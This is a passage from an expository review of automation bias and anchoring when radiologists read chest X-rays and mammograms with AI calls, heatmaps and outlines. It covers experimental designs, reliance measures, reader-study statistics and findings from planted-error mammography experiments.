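An explanation may instead leave the image looking the same but make the AI seem more accurate. This would be reasonable if good explanations came mainly with correct answers. If they are just as common with wrong answers, a good explanation should not move the radiologist in the worked case beyond 64%. Researchers could test this by showing radiologists the same AI calls with and without such explanations. Any extra movement would resemble the effect of the wheel, provided that the radiologists knew the explanations were uninformative. Extra movement would not always do harm, because radiologists who give the AI too little weight, as those studied by Agarwal and colleagues did, might end up closer to the benchmark,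 though for a bad reason.

Finally, a radiologist may rely on an explanation instead of searching the image for evidence, because accepting a finished argument is easier than rebuilding it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The task was not medical, but radiologists in a busy reading session are also tempted to save effort. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier evidence that automation bias grows as the machine's output becomes harder to verify. An explanation should therefore reduce the bias if it makes the output easier to check, but increase it if it only makes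 checking feel unnecessary.

A visibly misplaced mark, by contrast, gives the radiologist a reason to doubt the call. Suppose the heatmap falls on an irrelevant area in 5% of the AI's correct positive calls and 20% of its wrong ones. A positive call with a misplaced map then multiplies the odds by (0.73 × 0.05) / (0.27 × 0.20), or 0.68, so the radiologist should lower their estimate from 40% to 31%. A positive call with a well-placed map multiplies the odds by 3.2 and justifies an estimate of 68%, only four points more than the call alone. A misplaced map can therefore be much more informative than a well-placed one. It is useful as a warning only if it appears often enough, and misplaced maps were rare in the chest X-ray data from Chapagai and colleagues.

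### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias covers both errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, where they miss something the machine did not flag. The type of error depends on what the machine did, not on whether the patient ends up with a missed cancer or a needless recall. In both of Conti's imagined cases the radiologist misses something, but trusting a low malignancy score is an error of commission, while overlooking an unmarked mass is an error of omission.

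One wrong mark can lead to errors of both commission and omission. A box on a harmless cyst may cause a needless biopsy and also draw attention away from an unmarked cancer nearby. Explanations are better suited to preventing errors of commission. The radiologist can check the reason given for a wrong output, but when the software has overlooked a mass, there is usually no mark to question.

Radiologists also miss cancers without AI, so counting the errors of omission due to AI requires a comparison with unaided reading. If radiologists miss 20 of 100 cancers when reading alone and 30 of the same 100 when the software marks none of them, about ten of the 30 misses are due to the software's failure to mark the cancers.

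A negative call from the 73% accurate AI is also evidence, and should lower a radiologist's estimated probability of cancer from 40% to about 20%. Whether the decision should change too depends on the threshold for recall. A radiologist who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless recall should recall any woman whose probability of cancer is above 10%. At 20%, the radiologist would be right to lower the estimate but wrong to send the woman home without further tests. If the estimate had started at 15%, the same negative call would lower it to about 6%, and not recalling her would be the right decision on the evidence, even if she turned out to have cancer.

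## Experimental designs for measuring anchoring and automation bias

To measure the effect of an AI explanation, researchers need to know what a reader would have answered alone, and what the same reader would have answered after seeing the AI's answer without the explanation. A radiologist can read a film for the first time only once, so researchers have to make these comparisons using repeat readings or other readers, either of which can give misleading results.

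### A model experiment

Suppose 20 radiologists each read 100 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The researchers first need a correct diagnosis for each X-ray that depends on neither the AI nor the readers. CT scans can provide it, as they did in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*. A Bayesian benchmark also requires the researchers to tell the radiologists how common pneumothorax is in the set and how accurate the AI is.

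Twenty radiologists each read 100 films alone and record an answer for each. Ten of them, chosen at random, then see the AI's answers, and the other ten see the same answers with heatmaps. Both groups may revise their own answers. The AI is right on 80 films and wrong on 20, so each group produces 800 readings where the AI is right and 200 where it is wrong. The invented results below assume that both groups did equally well alone and that nobody changed an answer that matched the AI's.

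| | Unaided | With the AI's call | With the call and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| Correct when the AI is wrong | 60% | 45% | 33% |
| Correct overall | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| Switches from wrong to right | – | 80 | 104 |
| Switches from right to wrong | – | 30 | 54 |

Without the call-only group, the researchers would compare 76% with 81% and credit the heatmap with a gain that came entirely from the call. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as accuracy with it minus accuracy without it, which is zero in this example because 24 extra corrections and 24 extra mistakes cancel out. The researchers can see these changes only if they separate the films by whether the AI was right.

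Some studies with clinicians include a call-only group. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* randomly assigned radiologists to receive either an AI score or the same score with a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* assigned physicians to no AI, a standard answer or one of two kinds of explained answer. By contrast, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, compared physicians' unaided answers only with their answers after seeing both a language model's answer and its citations. They acknowledge they cannot tell which component produced the improvement.

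The unaided readings also provide the baseline for measuring the harm done by the software's wrong calls. That harm is the fall from 60% to 45%. The gap between 90% and 45% would overstate it, because the films that misled the software were harder for the radiologists even when they read unaided.

### Counting reliance

The AI can be right or wrong, and the reader can accept or reject its call, which gives four outcomes. The outcomes for the call-only group are as follows.

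| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 80 (under-reliance) |
| AI wrong | 110 (over-reliance) | 90 |

The radiologists accepted 55% of the AI's wrong calls, but in 80 of those 110 readings they had already given the same wrong answer alone, so the AI changed their answer in only 30. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts reliance only where the human and AI recommendations differ. Raw agreement with the AI is even less informative, since the radiologists' answers in the example already matched the AI's in 72% of readings before they saw them.

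With a recorded first answer, researchers can calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches from wrong to right / readings where the reader began wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / readings where the reader began right and the AI was wrong

For the call-only group, these rates are 80/160 (50%) and 90/120 (75%). With the heatmap, they are 65% and 55%. An explanation that helped readers tell good advice from bad would raise one rate, and ideally both, without lowering either. This heatmap raised the first rate but lowered the second because it made the radiologists more willing to accept the AI's calls, whether right or wrong.

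An overall score can hide such a pattern in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. With explanations, participants followed right advice more often (74.6% against 69.9%) but did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% against 40.0%). The paper warns against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

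Published rates of over-reliance are also hard to compare, because researchers define the term differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe three schemes for classifying reliance that were used in 22 experiments. When the reader's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong, the case counts as over-reliance under one scheme but is left out under another. When a reader drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, the switch is "correct AI reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

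Counting switches misses some influence. A radiologist who is 55% sure of a wrong answer may become 90% sure when the AI agrees, and stop looking. Asking for a probability as well as a yes or no would reveal the rise in confidence and allow a comparison with the Bayesian benchmark.

### Whether the reader or the AI goes first

Human-first reading, in which the radiologist records an answer before seeing the AI's output, is now the usual design. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 experiments. It shows when radiologists change their answers after seeing the output, but recording an answer first also changes the task. The radiologist has already searched the film when the heatmap appears, so the heatmap has less chance to narrow the search. The radiologist may also be reluctant to abandon a recorded answer. Human-first experiments may therefore understate anchoring in clinics where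 the AI's marks are on the screen from the start.

Designs in which readers answer first without AI and then with it can also overstate the AI's benefit, because a second look may correct some errors without any help. Chanda and colleagues note that their design cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look. The physicians in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* also answered twice, but on the second attempt some had a language model and others had internet search. Comparing these groups controls for the benefit of trying again. A simpler control would be to have some readers reconsider without help.

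AI-first reading captures effects on how radiologists search a film that a human-first design suppresses. However, it does not record what the radiologist would have said without the AI, so researchers have to use an unaided reading from another session or another person. They can estimate how many extra errors the AI caused on average, but cannot tell which errors those were. People also do not always give the same answer to the same film twice, so some changes in answer between sessions will have nothing to do with the AI.

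### The same readers or different ones

In a crossover study, each radiologist reads the same films with and without AI, usually with a washout period of some weeks in between so that they can forget the films. Because each radiologist is compared with themselves, differences in skill and in the difficulty of the films largely cancel out. The effects of memory and practice cancel out only if half the readers start with AI and half without. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* used this arrangement with 20 clinicians and a four-week washout.

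Studies with a fixed reading order are harder to interpret. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes on them and then, at least two weeks later, without the boxes. They took about five seconds longer per film with the boxes, but unfamiliarity with the task could explain some of the difference. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* used the opposite order, with unaided reading first and AI six weeks later, so any benefit of practice would make the AI look better.

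Parallel groups avoid both problems because each reader works under only one condition, but chance differences in skill between the groups add noise to the comparison. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* had 24 physicians in the control group and 24 in the standard-answer group. If physicians' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two such groups would have a standard error of 10 × √(2/24), or 2.9 points. A study of this size could easily miss an effect of less than about six points. The model experiment reduces this problem by collecting unaided readings from everyone before comparing the groups.

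### Planted and natural errors

A good AI makes few mistakes, so it is hard to study how people respond to them. The physician was initially right and the model wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues collected. Splitting those 48 by whether the physician thought a citation supported the model left groups of 23 and 25.

Planting errors solves the shortage and also lets researchers give some readers right advice and others wrong advice on the same case, so that the difficulty of the case cancels out. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, did this with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for imaginary patients. For wrong advice, they recommended a drug that experts had rated a poor choice for that patient. They also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model,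 to stop clinicians from forming a view of the AI's accuracy. This makes responses to individual errors easier to interpret, but it leaves no way to judge how much trust would have been reasonable.

Planted errors may differ from the errors a real system makes. A real false alarm often comes from a shadow that also looks suspicious to people, and an arbitrary one is easier to dismiss. Matsumoto and colleagues tried to address this by having a radiologist place the false boxes on features often mistaken for nodules, such as nipple shadows and overlapping ribs. They accept that these errors may still differ from those of a working product. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, excluded studies with simulated AI on the grounds that real models and explanation methods have limitations of their own.

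A compromise is to use a real model and select the cases. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) chose 80 chest X-rays from 160 so that the model was right on 70% of them. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. The researchers could then examine wrong calls with convincing explanations separately from wrong calls with poor ones, which are not separated in the two columns of the model experiment.

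### What eye tracking adds

When a radiologist misses a nodule that the AI did not mark, eye tracking can show whether they looked at it, which their recorded answers cannot. Matsumoto and colleagues measured how long each radiologist took to reach the lesion, how long their gaze stayed there and how much of the lungs it covered. If a radiologist never looked at the nodule, this suggests a failure of search. Looking at it for several seconds suggests that they saw it and dismissed it.

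The inference is imperfect, since people can look straight at something without noticing it. Trackers also lose data. For one of the three radiologists, the unaided session produced usable recordings for only 74 of the 96 films in the main analysis. That analysis covered only films with correctly placed boxes, so it shows how boxes change the search for a lesion they mark but provides little evidence about automation bias.

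### Heatmaps with no information in them

Comparison with the call-only group shows how much difference the heatmap made, but not why. The radiologists may have examined the highlighted area and found it convincing, or any coloured overlay might have made the software look more competent. A third group could settle this by seeing the same calls with uninformative heatmaps, such as maps from other patients. If these readers accepted the AI's calls as often as readers with genuine maps did, the content of the genuine maps would not explain their effect.

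A placebo with a hot spot on the shoulder would not be neutral, because it gives radiologists a reason to doubt the AI's call. A better placebo would put a hot spot of the usual size in a plausible part of the lung, chosen independently of the disease. Using both kinds would show whether radiologists notice an obvious misplacement, and whether they can tell the right location from one that only looks plausible.

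Reader studies with clinicians seem not to have tried placebo explanations. Ud Din and colleagues listed other explanation methods and AI without explanation as the comparisons of interest for their review of explanations in medical imaging, but did not list a placebo.

The closest control tested with clinicians is a one-sentence placebo explanation used by Jacobs and colleagues. In some of their scenarios, the only explanation was that recommendations were "based on patients' ICD-9 codes", the standard codes for diagnoses, which did not show why the model chose a particular drug. The researchers scored each choice from 0 to 1 against the ratings of five specialists. Clinicians averaged 0.357 with no recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, they averaged 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo and 0.262 with an explanation that listed features of the patient's history.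 Only the last score was significantly lower than the score with no recommendation.

These results give no sign that the presence of an explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive. They don't establish that its content does either, because the confidence intervals for the placebo (0.262 to 0.359) and the patient features (0.214 to 0.310) overlap. The placebo was also a dull sentence about codes, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a bright patch on a scan. Some evidence from people without medical training points the other way. Chanda and colleagues cite work in which citations raised trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random.

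Experiments that compare AI-assisted with unaided reading may also need a control group that uses a fake AI. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster when they believed they had AI support, even though the system was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. Part of any gain over unaided reading could therefore come from extra effort or confidence.

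### Why 1,000 readings are not 1,000 independent results

Each group in the model experiment produces 1,000 readings, but many of the radiologists will misread the same film if its pneumothorax is faint, and a radiologist who trusts the AI will accept its wrong calls on many films. An analysis that treats every reading as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

The problem is worst for the AI's errors. The 200 readings in the "AI wrong" row come from only 20 films, each read ten times. If the correlation between two radiologists' results on the same film is 0.3, the variance of the accuracy estimate is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be if the readings were independent. The 200 readings then carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. The standard error on the 45% accuracy rises from 3.5 to 6.8 percentage points, without allowing for differences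 between radiologists. Adding readers helps less and less because the number of films remains 20.

Mixed models deal with this by estimating how much results vary between readers and between cases. Kayser and colleagues used one for the chance that a participant would judge an X-ray correctly. In simplified form it is:

log-odds of a correct answer = AI correctness + explanation type + (AI correctness × explanation type) + reader + image

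The full model also includes the quality of the explanation. The term in brackets measures whether an explanation has a different effect when the AI is wrong, so it is the important one for automation bias. The reader and image terms account for differences in readers' skill and films' difficulty, but the model still treats an explanation as shifting every reader by the same amount, which may be untrue. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 34 dermatologists did better with explanations than with plain AI support, 20 did worse and 22 did not change, though chance alone would produce some of that spread.

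Multi-reader multi-case analysis, the standard method in radiology, allows for such differences. It usually works with each reader's area under the curve, which is the probability that the reader rates a diseased case as more suspicious than a healthy one. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives the Obuchowski–Rockette version:

θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢⱼ is the estimated area for reader j under condition i, and μ is the overall average. The effect of the condition is τᵢ, the reader's general skill is Rⱼ, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is how far that reader's response to the condition departs from the average. The errors εᵢⱼ are correlated because all readers read the same cases. Treating readers and cases as random samples allows the conclusions to extend to other radiologists and patients. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*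 used the related Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method, which estimates the same variation by recalculating the area with one case left out at a time.

Neither method can correct for a poor design. If every reader starts with AI, a mixed model's estimate of the AI's effect will include the effect of order. With only three readers, the estimate of how much readers differ is very imprecise. An area under the curve calculated over all cases combines cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong, so a study can miss automation bias even if its statistics are sound.

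### From the experiment to the clinic

Researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, and that choice can determine whether an explanation appears to help. In the model experiment, the heatmap made no difference to overall accuracy when the AI was wrong on 20% of films. If the radiologists behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong on 10%, the heatmap would raise their accuracy from 85.5% to 87%. At 30%, the rate Kayser and colleagues used, the heatmap would lower their accuracy from 76.5% to 75%. However, the radiologists' behaviour may depend on the error rate. Those who see a mistake every few films have reason to stay alert, but may stop checking after a month without one. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians for long enough to observe such changes.

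Disease is also far more common in most reader studies than in the clinic. Suppose an AI correctly identifies 90% of cancers and 90% of healthy women. If half the cases in an experiment are cancers, 90% of the AI's alarms are right, and a radiologist should usually follow them. In a screening programme with six cancers per 1,000 women, only about 5% of its alarms are right, so the same habit of accepting them would cause many needless recalls. Researchers can at least keep the AI's performance realistic when they add difficult cases. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* sampled its 250 cases so that the AI's sensitivity and specificity stayed close to those in the full patient group.

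Participants in an experiment know that their answers won't harm any patient. Kayser and colleagues offered double pay to the top fifth of participants, which encourages effort but doesn't reproduce the fear of missing a cancer. Working conditions can also be unrealistic. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students used their own devices, saw images one at a time, and couldn't return to an earlier one until the end of the examination.

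For these reasons, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) grades findings from simulated reading as signals, below effects demonstrated in randomised or prospective studies. But clinical trials are poorly suited to isolating the effect of an explanation. The mammography trial MASAI compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading, so it measured the combined effect of the risk scores, the marks and the new workflow. Trials also don't provide a full reference standard for the AI's errors, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed becomes known only if it is diagnosed later.

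## Mammography experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

Several experiments have shown radiologists deliberately wrong AI output on chosen mammograms, which a screening trial cannot do. Most use BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Category 1 means a normal breast, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless finding, 4 a suspicious finding and 5 a finding very likely to be cancer. Radiologists usually recommend a repeat examination after some months for category 3 and a biopsy for category 4, so an error of one category can delay a cancer diagnosis.

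### Wrong categories from a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category for the following shares of mammograms.

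| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

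These gaps don't directly measure harm, because the experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice. *Biasing influence of mental shortcuts on diagnostic decision making* (2022) included a comparison of this kind, but used misleading background information instead of AI output. It found that the same radiologists detected cancer in the same mammograms highly accurately when they did not have that information.

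The ten correct suggestions in a row also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Someone who knows nothing about a system's accuracy and then sees it get ten out of ten cases right should expect it to be right about (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%, of the time. The radiologists' system was right on 70% of the next 40 mammograms. Collins's argument about the student-prediction experiments implies that part of what looks like bias here was a sensible response to misleading experience.

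The figures released with RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show an interface with a heatmap that the radiologist could turn off, so the experiment is also not a clean baseline for AI without explanations.

### Heatmaps beside altered categories

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026) contains the most favourable result for heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the design. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 examinations, half of which showed cancer. They read them first without AI, then with an AI's BI-RADS-like category, and finally with the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap, leaving at least a month between sessions. The researchers shifted the AI's category by one step in 30% of the examinations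 without telling the radiologists.

In half of the readings with altered categories, the radiologist saw the AI's category before deciding, and the researchers counted following it as automation bias. In the other half, the radiologist recorded a judgement first, and the researchers counted a change from a correct judgement towards the wrong category as anchoring.

| Readings in which the radiologist followed the altered category | Category only | Category and heatmap |
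|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Human-first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The human-first rates are probably too low, because they include readings in which the radiologist's first judgement was already wrong. Unaided accuracy on the unaltered examinations was 86.2%. If it was similar on the altered ones, only about 155 of the 180 readings began with a correct judgement, and the 61 changes are 39% of those.

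On the unaltered examinations, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% with the category and heatmap, about four points higher than without help, so the heatmaps did not simply make them ignore the AI. This pattern is better than the one in the model experiment, where the heatmap made radiologists more willing to accept both right and wrong calls.

The least experienced radiologists followed the altered category most often, in 41.7% of AI-first readings and 38.3% of human-first readings. The most experienced followed it in 30.0% and 28.3%, respectively. With heatmaps, the AI-first rate among the least experienced fell to 20.0%, while the most experienced still followed about one in six altered categories. But each of these groups had two radiologists, and each percentage comes from 60 readings. The difference between 41.7% and 30.0% is seven readings, which one unusually trusting radiologist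 could produce.

### How much of the fall came from the heatmap

All six radiologists used the heatmaps last. By then they had read every examination twice and seen the altered categories once. They may have remembered some cases, or learned that the AI was often off by one category. Radiologists can adapt quickly to such a task. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, average reading time fell over only 50 mammograms, according to RSNA. Because all six radiologists followed the same order, practice could explain some of the fall seen with the heatmaps, and the counts do not show how much.

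The heatmaps may also have revealed the planted errors. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the AI's category but mentions none to the heatmap. Suppose the network rated a mass as category 4 and its heatmap strongly highlighted the mass, but the screen displayed category 3, "probably harmless". A radiologist might notice the mismatch and suspect a mistake. Real errors seldom come with this mismatch, because the same network produces both the wrong category and the heatmap.

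The clue may have been faint, because a Grad-CAM map shows where the evidence is, and the same mass could produce much the same map at category 3 or category 4. Researchers could test this by generating a map for the false category or by using the network's own mistakes. Another weakness of the alteration is that moving a category by one step makes it wrong only if it was right before. If the AI had rated a lesion one category too low, an upward shift would have corrected it.

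The published statistics leave the size of the effect uncertain too. For AI-first readings, the odds of following the AI fell from 65/115 (0.57) to 32/148 (0.22), an odds ratio of about 0.38. The human-first counts give about 0.41. Yet the paper's adjusted odds ratios are 0.56 and 0.61, closer to 1, indicating a weaker effect. An odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce the rate of following the AI from 36.1% to about 24%, whereas the counts show a fall to 17.8%.

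Adjustment should not have made this difference. It usually corrects for imbalances between the groups being compared, but the same radiologists read the same examinations in both sessions. A mixed-effects model allows for differences between readers and between cases, which normally moves an odds ratio further from 1.

The confidence intervals are also puzzlingly narrow. The interval for the 0.56 runs from 0.44 to 0.71, but treating the 360 AI-first readings as independent gives 0.23 to 0.62, which is about twice as wide on the logarithmic scale that such models use. Comparing each radiologist with themselves could narrow it somewhat, but halving the width would ordinarily take about four times as much data. The model may also have included readings of unaltered examinations, which would explain both the narrower intervals and the weaker effect, but this is a guess. Both calculations favour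 the heatmaps, but they give different estimates of how much difference the heatmaps made.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane tells trainees that a saliency map indicates where but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He recommends treating it as a prompt to look again.

### Experiments in which heatmaps made no clear difference

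A larger experiment found no such protection. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to give a BI-RADS category for each breast on 15 mammograms. The radiologists could open an AI suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. The radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

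In one part of the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned radiologists to receive AI suggestions alone, with a heatmap, or with a heatmap and a bar chart. The chart indicated how far features such as the shape and margin of a mass had supposedly influenced the AI. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors. In the other part, everyone received both explanations, and some radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls or both. The videos made no significant difference either.

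The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, most often before they opened the AI's suggestion. They viewed the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

Different radiologists worked under each condition, so practice could not have favoured the heatmaps, as it may have done in Pesapane's experiment. The heatmaps were less realistic, because a senior radiologist drew them by hand, marking the area most likely to be abnormal. The participants believed that they came from a real AI. Any drawing that showed a dangerous-looking lesion beside a category that was too low should have helped participants notice the error, but the group with heatmaps did no better. This is some evidence against the idea that a mismatch alone explains Pesapane's result.

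The readers in Pesapane's experiment were breast radiologists, while more than half of the 92 participants in the larger experiment read fewer than ten mammograms a week. The larger experiment split its participants into seven groups, of about 13 people each if the split was even, so the groups could have been too small to show a modest benefit.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested the parts of an AI's output one after another, using the network's own errors instead of planted ones. Four radiologists first classified 200 BI-RADS 4 masses as benign or malignant. Biopsies had established the diagnoses. The radiologists then saw a heatmap, then the network's prediction and finally its certainty, and could change their answer at each step.

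The heatmap alone did not significantly improve accuracy, and 55% of the changes that radiologists made after seeing only the heatmap were wrong. With all three pieces of information, average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.8%, even though the network itself was right on about 73% of the masses. The fixed sequence may have made the heatmap look less useful than it was, because radiologists who expected to see the prediction next had a reason to wait before changing an answer.

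The same four radiologists had classified the masses without AI on two occasions six weeks apart. Their agreement with their own earlier answers gave kappas between 0.31 and 0.60. If they called about half of the masses malignant each time, those kappas mean they changed between 20% and 35% of their answers. Some of the differences between sessions in Pesapane's experiment, as in any repeated reading of difficult mammograms, will therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

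### Cancers that the AI missed

In these experiments, the AI mostly gave the wrong category to something on the image. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the AI misses the cancer, using real errors made by a commercial product from Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. Biopsy results or three years of follow-up showed which women had cancer.

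The researchers deliberately chose a set of cases in which the AI had made many mistakes. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14. It was right about the other 32 women, 26 with cancer and six without. The software outlined each region that scored at least 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 and displayed the score as a percentage, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment therefore tested outlines with scores rather than heatmaps.

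The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

False marks had no comparable effect. Among the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared a median of 21% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which the AI outlined three areas and gave them scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores beside the marks may have lowered their suspicion.

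Because the sessions ran in a fixed order, the readers may instead have become less inclined to recall women by the second session. They would then have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women even without any influence from the AI. The eye-tracking results offer some evidence against this. Taib and colleagues, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), found that visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. A general change in habits should have appeared in the other cases too, though the set had only six healthy women whom the AI had correctly cleared.

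The changes in gaze were small. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. On the healthy women with false marks, individual fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie reports this second result for the missed cancers, which contradicts the abstract by Taib and colleagues. The researchers attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search, but such a small average change seems unlikely to account for the loss of four or five cancers in 14. Some readers may have looked straight at a lesion and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

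Radiologists in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues were also misled more often by falsely reassuring advice. 73% of their ratings were too low when the AI's category was too low, and 58% were too high when it was too high. Only four suggestions were wrong in each direction, so differences between the mammograms could explain the gap.

The effect of AI misses on a screening programme depends on how common they are. In Taib's set, the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and readers respond as they did in the experiment. The 32-point fall in sensitivity on those cancers would reduce overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which an improvement of 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset. In the completed MASAI trial results that Sánchez reviews, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI-supported reading and 73.8% with standard double reading, while specificity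 was 98.5% in both groups. Despite this net gain, radiologists using the AI may have missed some cancers they would have found without it.

### Why a heatmap helps little when the AI marks nothing

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared how 12 screening radiologists searched mammograms with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that with AI, the radiologists spent more time on the regions the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the cancer is in a flagged region, but risks missing cancer elsewhere. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists who used computer-aided detection, an older kind of marking software, were more likely to miss abnormalities that the software had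 missed.

A heatmap cannot easily correct this, because it comes from the same network that missed the cancer. If the network responded weakly to the lesion, a Grad-CAM map for "cancer" will show cool colours there. The radiologist could take these to mean that the area is normal, when they only mean that the network detected little there to support "cancer".

Changing the display doesn't solve the problem. If the software shows maps only for suspicious examinations, the radiologist sees no map when the AI has missed the cancer. If it shows a map for every examination and colours each one relative to its own hottest point, it will highlight something on nearly every mammogram, however weak the evidence. With six cancers per 1,000 women, almost none of those highlights would mark a cancer, and radiologists would soon learn to ignore them.

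Marks are more useful for near misses, in which the network responded to the lesion but scored it just below the cut-off. At the setting used in Taib's experiment, Lunit outlined lesions that scored 10 but not those that scored 9. Lowering the cut-off would reveal some missed cancers, but readers would have more marks to check. They took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more. AuntMinnie quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should reduce missed cancers without adding prompts.

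Pesapane's result is not direct evidence about this danger. His team changed the category but, as far as the published description shows, left the network's map in place, so a radiologist usually had a highlighted area to examine. In the cases where the performance of Taib's readers fell most, the AI had not highlighted the cancer.

A negative AI result can come with a statement about the AI's reliability, even when there is nothing to mark on the mammogram. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one such system, presented at the RSNA radiology conference. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value (the share of negative results that were correct) of 94.6%. In a programme with six cancers per 1,000 women, calling every mammogram negative would be correct 99.4% of the time, so the 94.6% must come from a set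 with far more cancers than ordinary screening. In ordinary screening, a radiologist would have to decide how often a warning about a negative result justified a second search.

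## Heatmaps and boxes in other imaging tasks

The mammography experiments gave conflicting results on whether heatmaps protect readers from wrong advice, and none was designed to test heatmaps that visibly revealed the AI's mistake. A chest X-ray trial tested such heatmaps. The researchers trained AI models to rely on irrelevant features, then showed clinicians the heatmaps those models produced.

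### Heatmaps that exposed a bad reason

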